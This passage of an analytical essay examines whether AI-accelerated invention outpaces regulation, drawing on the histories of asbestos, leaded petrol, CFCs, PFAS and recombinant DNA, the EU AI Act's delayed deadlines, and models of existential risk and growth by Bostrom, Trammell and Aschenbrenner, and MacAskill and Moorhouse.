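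*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Evidence hasn't brought them together. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk Magazine, 2026) reports that they stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they began with different assumptions about the world, not just about AI.

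Moll has bet that American output per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year up to 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against such growth, so anyone betting on it would need to think it at least 20% likely. But the bet can't settle the main dispute, because Moll would win even if the economy grew 10% every year.

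Moll and Imas also expect a large acceleration, to growth of 4–5%, which is more than double the rate the United States has kept up for 150 years. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, and doubt only that output will follow quickly. Invention could therefore speed up years before economic growth does.

### What would show acceleration elsewhere

Many of the usual measures of invention will be unreliable, because AI makes it easier to write papers and patents and to propose new compounds. It is better to measure whether an invention works.

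Performance curves for physical technologies are the most promising way to detect faster invention. Singh and colleagues estimated that batteries and fuel cells improve by about 13% a year. At that rate, performance rises by 45% in three years. At twice the rate it would double, a difference large enough to detect despite measurement error. A similar speed-up in several unrelated technologies, such as solar cells, engines and crop yields, would be strong evidence that AI is speeding up invention outside software.

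New drug approvals are a late measure of whether AI is speeding up medicine, because a drug often takes a decade to reach the market. Two earlier signs are the time between choosing a biological target and starting human trials, and the share of candidates that succeed in the first trials that test whether a drug works. The success rate matters more, because a laboratory could easily send more weak candidates into trials.

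Chemists could track new classes of reaction instead of new compounds. According to Restrepo, the number of new classes has grown at most linearly since 1900. Economists could check whether productivity growth, adjusted for how hard people and machines work, rises in manufacturing, farming and construction as well as in the information sector.

All these measures could improve simply because companies spend more on research, so each should be reported alongside research spending. Randomised trials would give clearer evidence. A large company could give AI tools to randomly chosen laboratories a year before the others and compare how many of each group's ideas passed physical tests.

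## How long does it take to bring a new hazard under control?

If AI speeds up invention, people will have more new products to check for harm and less time to check each one. In the past, someone had to notice the harm, others had to confirm it, and a government had to write rules and enforce them. Any of these steps could take decades.

### The dilemma of control

The best-known explanation for the delay comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains his argument that regulators usually lack either knowledge or control. While a technology is young, it is still changing and few people use it, so nobody knows its harms well enough to regulate them. The harms become clear once the technology is in wide use, but by then factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change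 "has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016).

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He thought control was possible, and advised people to prefer technologies and policies that they could cheaply reverse if those choices turned out to be wrong.

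Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise old rules and court cases drag on, so some technologies come under outdated rules and others under none.

Delay matters more for technologies that improve quickly. Suppose a law takes seven years to go from proposal to application. At the rates Singh and colleagues estimated, drugs would improve by about 60% in that time, combustion engines 2.5-fold and semiconductor devices twelvefold. By then, a law written for chips might no longer make sense, though one written for engines still would.

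The pacing problem can't be the whole explanation, though. Asbestos is a mineral that hardly changed, yet Britain took a hundred years to ban it after the first warning.

### Five hazards

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects the histories of fourteen hazards, including asbestos and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans). The table adds leaded petrol, PFAS (long-lasting fluorine compounds used in non-stick and waterproof coatings) and recombinant DNA (made by joining DNA from different organisms).

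| Hazard | Commercial use began | First credible warning | First binding limits | Years from warning to limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 (UK) | 33 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1925 | 1973 (US) | 48 |
| CFCs | Early 1930s | 1974 | 1978 (US, most spray cans) | 4 |
| PFAS | Late 1940s | 1961 inside a company, about 2000 in public | 2006 (EU, one group of PFAS) | 45 or 6 |
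| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | 1973 | 1976 (US) | 3 |

Regulators knew about the danger of asbestos much earlier than the dilemma suggests. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was injuring workers and that the particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the patient's claim. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the agency's report, that other inspectors repeated Deane's warning in 1909 and 1910.

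The government commissioned a proper study in 1928, and it took about two years. Among 363 workers, 66% of those with at least twenty years in the industry had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, but none of those with less than four years did. The first regulations followed in 1931. Most of the 33-year delay therefore passed before anyone did the study, although Deane had already proposed the kind of mortality statistics it needed.

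The warning about leaded petrol came even sooner. In 1924 the lead additive killed several workers at the American plants that made it, and in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poison would act so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A government committee wanted evidence of harm to the public, which couldn't yet exist for such a new product, and it found no good grounds for a ban. The industry kept to a voluntary limit for decades.

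Some of the early evidence about PFAS was private. A DuPont toxicologist warned colleagues in 1961 that one of these compounds enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. The public heard little until 2000, when 3M announced that it would stop making a related compound, PFOS, which had been found in people's blood around the world.

CFCs fit Collingridge's account of early ignorance much better. Chemists thought them mostly harmless because they were non-toxic and didn't burn or corrode (Kunnas, 2022, *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary”*). CFCs had been in production for about forty years when Mario Molina and Frank Rowland showed in 1974 that ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere could break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. But CFCs were easier to control than the dilemma predicts. The United States banned them in most spray cans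 within four years, partly because cheap substitutes existed. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits them worldwide, took effect fifteen years after the warning.

Recombinant DNA is the one case in which limits came before commercial use. Biologists warned of the risks in 1973 and paused some experiments in 1974. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the laboratories it funded. Regulators approved the first drug made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, six years later.

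Asilomar worked under unusually good conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same funder, and no industry yet had money to lose. But the biologists had little knowledge to go on, as Collingridge would expect. The disasters they feared didn't happen, and the government began relaxing the rules in 1978.

### Has the delay become shorter?

In the table, limits came 33 to 48 years after the warnings of 1898, 1925 and 1961, but three to six years after those of 1973, 1974 and 2000. A speed-up is plausible, because the United States and other rich countries set up environmental agencies around 1970. But five cases are too few to establish a trend, and the PFAS figure depends on whether a company's internal warning counts.

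The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The European Environment Agency calls its cases "well-known hazards", and they are well known mostly because people were harmed. We can't use them to estimate how often early warnings are wrong, or how often a quick response prevents harm so completely that nobody writes about the hazard.

It also makes recent delays look too short. If someone raised a valid warning about a chemical in 1990 and no government has acted on it, the delay is already 36 years, but the chemical can't appear in a table of first limits. The estimates of how quickly technologies reach new countries had a similar bias.

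The first limits on a hazard may also do little to control it. British authorities brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 asbestos rules before 1968, and the rules covered only parts of manufacturing, missing insulation workers and other users at higher risk. Asbestos imports into what is now the European Union didn't peak until the mid-1970s. Even the 1969 British dust standard would have left about one worker in ten with asbestosis, according to the cancer researcher Julian Peto. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, and the EU followed a year later.

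Part of the delay is biological. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, and lung cancer after 20 to 25. By the time workers fall ill, their factory has usually improved its dust control. Their illnesses show that the old conditions were dangerous, but nobody has worked under the new ones long enough to show whether they are safe. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna". In 1964 researchers presented a study of one regulated factory as support for the idea that the hazard might be gone, but too few years had passed to tell.

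Faster technological change makes this problem worse. If a material changes every five years, each version will be replaced before anyone has used it for twenty years. Laboratory tests can give earlier evidence, but only of harms that someone thinks to test for.

### Can regulators keep up with new chemicals?

The number of registered chemicals is now so large that some scientists think assessment has fallen behind for good. Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the safe operating space of the planetary boundary for novel entities*, argued that the world makes and releases "novel entities" faster than it can assess and monitor them. Novel entities are synthetic chemicals, plastics and other materials that are new to the planet, at least in such quantities. Their argument is part of the planetary boundaries framework, which tries to define how much pressure people can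 put on the Earth's natural systems without destabilising them.

In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary boundaries* (2022), researcher Patricia Villarrubia-Gómez says that chemical production has risen 50-fold since 1950 and will triple again by 2050. Those figures imply that the growth rate will fall from about 5.6% a year to 4%, though each year will add more tonnes than the last.

Tonnage is a poor guide to regulators' workload, however, because they can assess a substance once no matter how much of it factories make. The number of new substances matters more, and the US list of industrial chemicals has hardly grown in recent years. The backlog is a larger problem. According to Altiorem's research summary, *Outside the safe operating space of the planetary boundary for novel entities*, companies had registered about 23,000 substances in the EU by 2020. Regulators had not assessed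 roughly 80% of them, excluding those used up in making other chemicals.

The time needed to clear the backlog depends little on the pace of invention. Suppose regulators around the world assessed 1,000 substances a year while companies introduced 100. Regulators would need nearly 400 years to work through the 350,000 chemicals and mixtures already registered, as well as any new ones. Stopping all new chemicals would shorten that by only about 40 years.

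Kunnas agrees that the world has probably passed a safe level but objects that Persson and colleagues never show where the limit lies. He argues that they describe a limit on society's ability to screen chemicals, not on what the planet can absorb. He wants a moratorium on new chemicals until regulators have cleared the backlog. In their *Response to Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space”* (2022), Persson and colleagues conceded that they had no quantitative boundary and said they were not calling for zero production.

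Other scientists later set the boundary at zero anyway, reasoning that the only safe amount of an unassessed substance is none. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), who include several of Persson's co-authors, reject that limit in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* as unattainable, and as undesirable for societies that rely on these materials. They propose tracking production, build-up in the environment and biological effects separately. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* calls quantifying a single limit for all novel entities an "insurmountable task" and proposes a limit for PFAS alone. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm object to the whole framework in *A Reply to Rockström et al.*, arguing that its central terms, such as "safe operating space", are too vague to test.

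The objections weaken the claim that the world has crossed a planetary threshold, but the backlog remains. Faster screening would help with ordinary poisons but wouldn't necessarily catch another hazard like CFCs because, as Kunnas notes, normal tests of toxicity and persistence can't rule out unforeseen effects.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, is a current test of whether lawmakers can keep up with a fast-changing technology. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when OpenAI's main model was GPT-3, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out.

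| Date | Step in the law | OpenAI's main model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the text | GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the Act | GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 (released five days later) |
| December 2026 | Ninth ban takes effect | GPT-6 series |

The original proposal sorted AI systems by their use. During negotiations, Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The slow process had one advantage, since a law passed in 2022 would probably have needed amending almost at once.

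The Act's strictest requirements cover high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026. The delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements for high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed, and those for products from 2 August 2028, more than seven years after.

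The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the change to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, not to the pace of AI. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

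The amending law makes people wait an extra 16 months for protection. It says that its changes don't reduce protection, which may be true of the requirements once they apply. If the recent pace continues, the length of software task that AI can complete will grow about twentyfold during the delay alone. A rule about hiring software can still work after such a change, because it applies whichever model the software uses, but the evidence on which regulators based their technical guidance may be out of date.

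Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that the delay only gives Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that later deadlines do not solve this problem.

Other parts of the Act have moved faster. Eight bans, including one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The amending law added a ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amending law. Banning a practice takes much less technical preparation than specifying how thousands of companies should test their systems.

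The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The Commission has not yet requested technical standards for these models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the same presumption of compliance as following standards would. For high-risk systems, the standards bodies have a year left before the first new deadline. If they are late again, the EU will have to apply the rules without most of the standards or postpone the rules a second time.

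## Does faster change make the world more dangerous?

If laws and safety tests take a fixed number of years, faster invention can make the world more dangerous, but it can also make no difference or make the world safer, depending on where the danger comes from.

Nuclear weapons have created several kinds of danger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed them. That danger would have come at a single moment, but nuclear arsenals have posed some danger in every year since. The early years of the arms race were probably the least stable, because the superpowers did not have weapons that could survive a surprise attack until the mid-1960s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes these episodes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

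### The same thousand technologies at two speeds

Suppose people will introduce 1,000 more technologies, either over the next 100 years or over the next 10.

If 1,000 new technologies each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one altogether is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, whether the technologies arrive over 100 years or 10. The faster schedule raises the annual risk from about 1% to about 9.5%, but lasts a tenth as long.

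Now suppose the danger comes from technologies that already exist, and the risk is 1% a year until the thousandth new technology makes the world safe. The chance of escaping is then 0.99^100, or 37%, on the slow schedule and 0.99^10, or 90%, on the fast one.

Finally, suppose new technologies are each risky, but people get better at handling them with time. The risk per technology starts at 0.1% and halves every 25 years, however many technologies arrive. The chance of escaping is then 71% on the slow schedule and 42% on the fast one, because most of the fast schedule's technologies arrive before the risk has fallen much.

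| Source of danger | Chance of escape over 100 years | Chance of escape over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each new technology | 37% | 37% |
| Each year in a risky state | 37% | 90% |
| Each new technology, with protection that improves over time | 71% | 42% |

The case for stopping invention also depends on the source of danger. If the danger comes from each new technology, stopping after the first hundred leaves a 90% chance of escape. If it comes from each year spent in a risky state, the 1% risk continues every year after invention stops, and the chance of escape falls below 1% within 500 years.

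People alive today may also care about when a catastrophe happens, as well as civilisation's total risk. If danger comes with each new technology, the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 63% on the fast schedule and 10% on the slow one. Someone who mainly wants to survive the decade should prefer the slow schedule, although the total risk is the same.

### An urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

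His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the materials, and a few hundred people would probably each have destroyed a city.

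Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

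Besides a weapon that anyone can build, a black ball could be a military technology that rewards whichever state attacks first. It could also be a technology that leads millions of people to each do a little harm, as they do by emitting greenhouse gases, or one with a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

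Bostrom sees only two general protections, very effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by AI. He calculates that, at $140 a person, this would cost less than 1% of the world's yearly output. He does not claim that such surveillance would be desirable overall or that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

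The record so far is less reassuring than it seems. If people have introduced 1,000 technologies without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per technology is about 0.3%. At that risk, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 safely would be only 5%. However many technologies have been introduced safely, the record can't rule out a 95% chance of catastrophe over the next equal number.

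The danger depends on how soon the total number of inventions doubles, which depends on what counts as an invention. At its present rate, the US patent office would take almost forty years to grant as many patents as it has granted so far. If only new technology codes count, the total is hardly growing, because new codes have been rare for more than a century.

### Objections to the urn

One invention can change how dangerous another is, which Bostrom's simplest picture leaves out by giving each ball a fixed colour. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay for the Progress Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes. For example, cheap, effective vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could all defend against engineered diseases. If an urn holds one black ball and its antidote, someone who draws them one at a time has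 a 50% chance of getting the black ball first, while someone who draws both together is safe. He concludes that more people should be inventing at once, and that faster progress shortens the time between a danger and its remedy.

This argument depends on every black ball having an antidote, and nobody knows whether that is true. It also depends on antidotes working from the day they are invented, but a vaccine protects people only after it has been made and given to them. Bostrom accepts that vulnerabilities can close when protection arrives, but thinks that for some, such as nuclear weapons, adequate protection may be impossible.

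The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the draws as random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he knows how the main groups of parts work together. But the mechanic is working on a car that already exists. A map of future technology would be most useful for inventions far from present knowledge, where it would also be least reliable.

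Both critics think Bostrom's remedy could be dangerous. Tabarrok notes that states have caused many of history's deadliest events, often within their own borders, and that a global surveillance state would have strong reasons to crush dissent. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates the embittered people who would want to destroy civilisation. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, and a fictional case can show that this process is conceivable but not how common it is.

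Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that catastrophe may not require a "black ball" invention, because a certain kind of complexity can make a society fragile. Counting dangerous inventions would miss this risk. A better warning sign would be how quickly essential services come to depend on the same few systems, which is a measure of how technology spreads.

### Can growth buy safety?

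In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most developed argument for faster change. They study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of such a catastrophe per year. Adding it up over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is

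S = e^(-X)

If the hazard rate stays at any fixed level above zero, X is infinite and S is zero. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Then

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed at which technology passes through each level. Doubling that speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the cumulative risk. Faster progress can make next year more dangerous by bringing a riskier level sooner, but still reduce the cumulative risk.

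This doesn't explain why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that safety is a luxury. In their main model, a society able to consume A chooses to consume only a fraction, x, and gives up the rest to reduce risk:

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk, α measures how much technology raises it, and β measures how well sacrifices lower it. A planner chooses x to maximise people's welfare over time, giving less weight to the distant future. While people are poor, the planner sets x at 1 and risk rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and risk falls.

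In their simulation, today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden leap equal to ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This small gain would disappear if the leap itself carried a one-off extra risk of 1.1%.

Some evidence suggests that richer societies do more to keep people safe. *Securing Posterity*, Aschenbrenner's essay in the magazine Works in Progress, compares the American responses to the 1918 flu and Covid-19. In 1918 restrictions were milder and lasted about a month on average, although the flu was arguably deadlier. But people in 2020 could work from home and hope for a vaccine, so wealth is not the only possible explanation.

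### What the result depends on

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on several assumptions. One is that each doubling of consumption adds less to welfare than the last (γ above 1). They set γ to 1.5, a standard estimate. If γ is 1 or lower, the planner never gives up enough consumption and catastrophe is certain in the end. Safety measures must also be effective enough (β above α) that a society could reduce risk by holding consumption constant and spending all its extra output on safety.

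Governments must then make the sacrifices. In the long run of the simulation, the share of potential consumption that a society actually consumes falls by about 1.2% a year, which would leave it at only about 30% after a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the true effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but the gap between that spending and the sacrifice in the simulation is enormous.

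Assuming a single planner is an even bigger simplification. Carl Shulman, in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. This is a strong objection, because the United States and the Soviet Union built their largest nuclear arsenals when they were much richer than they had been in 1945.

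With the simulation's other values, survival requires A to eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time. If TFP rises by a constant amount each year, as Philippon's evidence suggests, output per hour grows only like time to the power of 1.5. In the model, the hazard rate would then fall too slowly, and a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. To apply this argument, we therefore need to know how fast the whole economy's productive capacity is growing, and we can't learn this from patent counts and the progress of a few fast technologies alone.

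If the danger comes from introducing technologies, the effect of speed is less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this case by making the hazard rate, or yearly risk, proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ, where dA/dt is the speed of technological change. If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on the total risk, as in Charles Jones's *Life and Growth*, where each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette. If ζ is 2, because simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk but halves the time it lasts, so the total risk doubles.

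Good policy can make speed helpful even when ζ is above 1, but this result depends partly on the model's assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That assumption fits wastewater testing for new diseases but not protective equipment, which each laboratory needs separately. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This supports some growth over none but doesn't show whether the present rate is too high or too low.

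In their counterexample, safety policy tightens over time regardless of technology. Suppose the hazard rate is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x, which reflects safety policy, falls as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Their case for faster technological change therefore requires safety policy to respond quickly enough to technology.

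### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, competition for resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. Better technology could also improve how people live and make decisions together.

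According to Forethought's summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the cognitive labour that AI models supply is growing more than twentyfold a year. Discoveries may grow more slowly than this effort. If duplicated work means that new ideas increase only with the square root of effort (λ = 0.5), twenty times the effort yields about 4.5 times the ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely even if AI companies soon stop adding computing power, but only once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers.

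Some institutions couldn't keep up if progress were ten times as fast as it is today. An American president's four-year term would cover forty years of change at today's pace. The thirteen years between the first warning about CFCs in 1974 and the signing of the treaty that limited them in 1987 would cover 130 years of change. A government could change its election dates, but diseases such as asbestos cancers would still develop slowly, and children would still need about twenty years to grow up and train for a profession.

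AI could speed up other work, such as drafting rules, summarising public comments and searching safety data for early signs of harm. But if negotiation, hearings and votes take up half the time needed to make a rule, instant drafting and analysis would only halve the total. Governments could gain more by preparing before the technology arrives, for example by agreeing which test results would trigger a ban.

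How much time regulators have to respond depends on how fast a technology spreads as well as how fast it is invented. A new refrigerant does little damage until factories have sold a great deal of it, so regulators have some warning. A recipe for a disease could do its full damage after reaching one person. For that kind of technology, data on household adoption are almost irrelevant, and the time available depends on how quickly the skill and money needed to use it fall.

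### Speeding up the right technologies

So far, "faster" has mostly meant that everything speeds up together. Bostrom proposes differential technological development, or delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of inventions matters.

For example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a protection against it in 15, and each year between them carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 5%. If both arrive in half the time, the gap falls to two and a half years and the risk to 2.5%. Delaying only the dangerous technology by three years cuts the risk to 2%, and bringing the protection forward by five years removes it. Suppose the protection also takes four years to install, regardless of the pace of invention. The original gap is then nine years,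 and doubling the speed of invention shortens it only to six and a half.

Some choices about which technologies to develop are easy. Bostrom advises against working on biological weapons or on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He favours better monitoring of disease outbreaks. In his urn metaphor, he suggests that the balls have textures that hint at their colours, and that strings tie some balls together, so pulling out one brings others with it.

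Most of the difficulty comes from the links between useful and dangerous technologies. Tabarrok notes that cheaper vaccine manufacturing could also make it easier to produce pathogens. Laser enrichment of uranium could supply power stations as well as bombs. A ban would mostly stop companies that obey the law, while a government seeking a bomb could ignore it. Even a purely defensive invention can increase danger. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. It would help a country defend itself, but neither side could still be sure of its ability to answer a nuclear attack, so both would have more reason to strike first.

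People can also be confidently wrong about which technologies are protective. Chemists around 1930 would reasonably have counted CFCs among them, but about forty years later researchers showed that CFCs could destroy ozone.

Dangerous projects are even harder to sort out when they are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 research projects are dangerous, and reviewers judge projects correctly 90% of the time. If they stop every project they judge dangerous, they will stop nine dangerous projects and 99 harmless ones, perhaps including some that would have led to protections. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on a few fields where dangerous projects are more common. They could also ask for extra precautions instead of stopping a project, so that a mistake would do less harm.

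To tell whether protection is improving faster than danger is growing, we would need to track each separately over time. For engineered diseases, we could track the cost and skill needed to make a pathogen, and the time from detecting a new disease to vaccinating most people. General measures of biotechnology can't replace these. For example, the price of DNA sequencing fell by almost half each year in the two decades to 2022, but cheaper sequencing helps doctors identify a new virus and could also help someone trying to build one.
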